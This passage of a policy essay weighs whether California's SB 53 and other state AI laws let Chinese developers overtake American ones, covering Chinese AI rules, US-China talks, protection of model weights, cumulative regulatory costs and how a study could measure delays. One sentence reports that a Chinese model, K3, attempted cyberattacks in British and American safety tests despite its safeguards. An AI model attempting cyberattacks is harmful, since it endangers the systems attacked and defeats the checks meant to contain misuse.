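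The claim that delays would let Chinese developers overtake American ones is weaker if Chinese models improve partly by copying American models. Delaying an American release can then delay the Chinese models that would have copied it, so the gap shrinks by less than the delay. A developer that depends on copying would also find it hard to pull ahead, because it would run out of better models to learn from. By the same logic, rules that push American companies to release models sooner and more openly could help Chinese developers more than a pause would.

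### How far China restrains its own developers

Chinese companies must follow China's own AI rules, even if they ignore American state laws, as Lehane predicted. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data and prevent content that the state forbids. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 generative AI services. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

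China's rules are stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because a Chinese company generally has to deal with a regulator before it launches a public chatbot, while a Californian company can release its model on the same day it publishes its transparency report. If paperwork alone were enough to make developers fall behind, it should be holding back China's developers too.

The Chinese rules do less about catastrophic risks. They concentrate on political control, illegal content and consumer protection, and they exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the mainland public. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests, so the rules evidently did not lead Moonshot to give it strong protections against misuse. Chinese developers are therefore restrained, but mostly in different ways from American ones, and the claim that they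 are free of American safety duties remains largely true.

That could change if the two governments agree on common limits. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both countries were voicing concern about AI. Axios reported that, after a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

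None of this binds a company in Hangzhou or San Francisco, but it weakens the assumption that China will always refuse limits that the United States accepts. Lifland argues that an American slowdown could show China that the United States is serious and make a deal easier to negotiate. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, still thinks pausing AI development is infeasible. State laws are unlikely to affect such negotiations much, since a governor can't offer China anything in return.

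### Protecting the weights

If a Chinese intelligence service stole the weights of the best American model, the United States would lose much of its lead at once. Supporters of SB 53 argue that the law makes such a theft less likely because it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to do what they describe. Astral Codex Ten calls SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation in force and argues that safety rules might even increase the American lead.

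Even a small benefit could outweigh a short delay. Suppose the lead is six months and a law delays American developers by three days. The law would make up for that delay if it lowered by 1.7 percentage points the chance of a theft that wiped out the lead. Anthropic evidently thinks security justifies waiting much longer than three days, since Amodei gave better protection for the model's weights as a main reason for the six-week delay.

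It is unknown whether SB 53 achieves even this much. The law sets no minimum security standard, so a company can comply by describing weak security and maintaining it. The state also depends on outsiders to notice when a company does not do what it described, and companies may redact the details that outsiders would need. The law does nothing to prevent copying a model through its outputs, because the developer sells access to them. The security argument would be much stronger for a law that required specific protections against foreign intelligence services.

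### Why small burdens might still matter

Opponents can argue that SB 53 was the first in a series of laws, without showing that it alone will let China win. The Astral Codex Ten essay predicted that supporters would ask for outside audits next, and Illinois soon required them. OpenAI's Lehane has written that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". California's attorney general has proposed speed limits on AI. Opponents who waited for a law strict enough to cause a serious delay might find that earlier laws had already established the principle of regulating AI.

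The same author considers ten rules that each add 10% to training costs. Together they would double the costs and, by the conversion above, use up most or all of the measured lead. Nobody has proposed such a set in any state, but the example shows that burdens that look harmless separately could matter together. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that teams, policies and review committees "slow down development".

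In a close race, a short delay could also decide who first reaches an important capability. Suppose the final margin between the two countries is equally likely to fall anywhere in an 18-month range that includes a tie. A three-day delay would have about a 0.5% chance of changing the winner, and a six-week delay about an 8% chance. Someone who believes that the first country to build superhuman AI will dominate the other could reasonably want a good reason before accepting even the smaller risk. But the same person should be at least as worried about stolen weights and exported chips, which could shift the margin by months.

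Opponents can add that the federal government could set security rules instead. Like OpenAI's similar argument in 2024, this is a good reason to want a federal law but a weaker reason to have no state law until Congress passes one.

The argument that state AI laws help China is also stronger against other kinds of state regulation. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to trail in chips and models for years and hopes to win by putting AI to use faster in factories, schools and weapons. A law that makes thousands of businesses assess every use of AI, as Colorado's original law might have done, could slow American adoption much more than a duty on five rich developers. Competition with China is therefore a reason to scrutinize rules for AI users, even if it is a weak reason to oppose SB 53.

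### How a study could measure the effect

No study isolates the effect of state law on the gap between American and Chinese models. Comparing the gap before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would not isolate it either, because chip sales, federal limits on releases, copying and European rules all changed at around the same time. The benchmarks also can't reliably detect a difference of a few weeks.

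Release dates alone would not be much better. Suppose five developers each released three major models before the law and three after it, and the time between releases normally varied with a standard deviation of 60 days. The standard error of the comparison would be about 22 days, so researchers could detect only a delay longer than roughly six weeks, far more than the enacted laws plausibly cause.

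A useful study would measure delay inside the companies. Researchers would need confidential access to staff records and project schedules showing when each developer planned and began its training runs, first used the model in-house and released it. For every postponement, they would ask whether the company would have made it without a state law. Emails and plans written at the time would be better evidence than interviews, because a company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it for delays. The researchers would also have to separate work required by the states from work that the European Union required or the company chose to do.

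New York's duties begin in January 2027 and Illinois's audits a year later, so researchers could collect schedules now and see whether delays increase after each date. Developers below the $500 million revenue line could serve as a comparison group, although few of them train models of similar size. To estimate the effect on China, the study would also need to measure how much each delay set back the most advanced American models, and how much of that delay Chinese developers shared because they were copying American models. If legal duties postponed every major training run by a month, the overtaking claim would have serious support. A delay of a day or two would be smaller than the error in any current estimate of the American lead.
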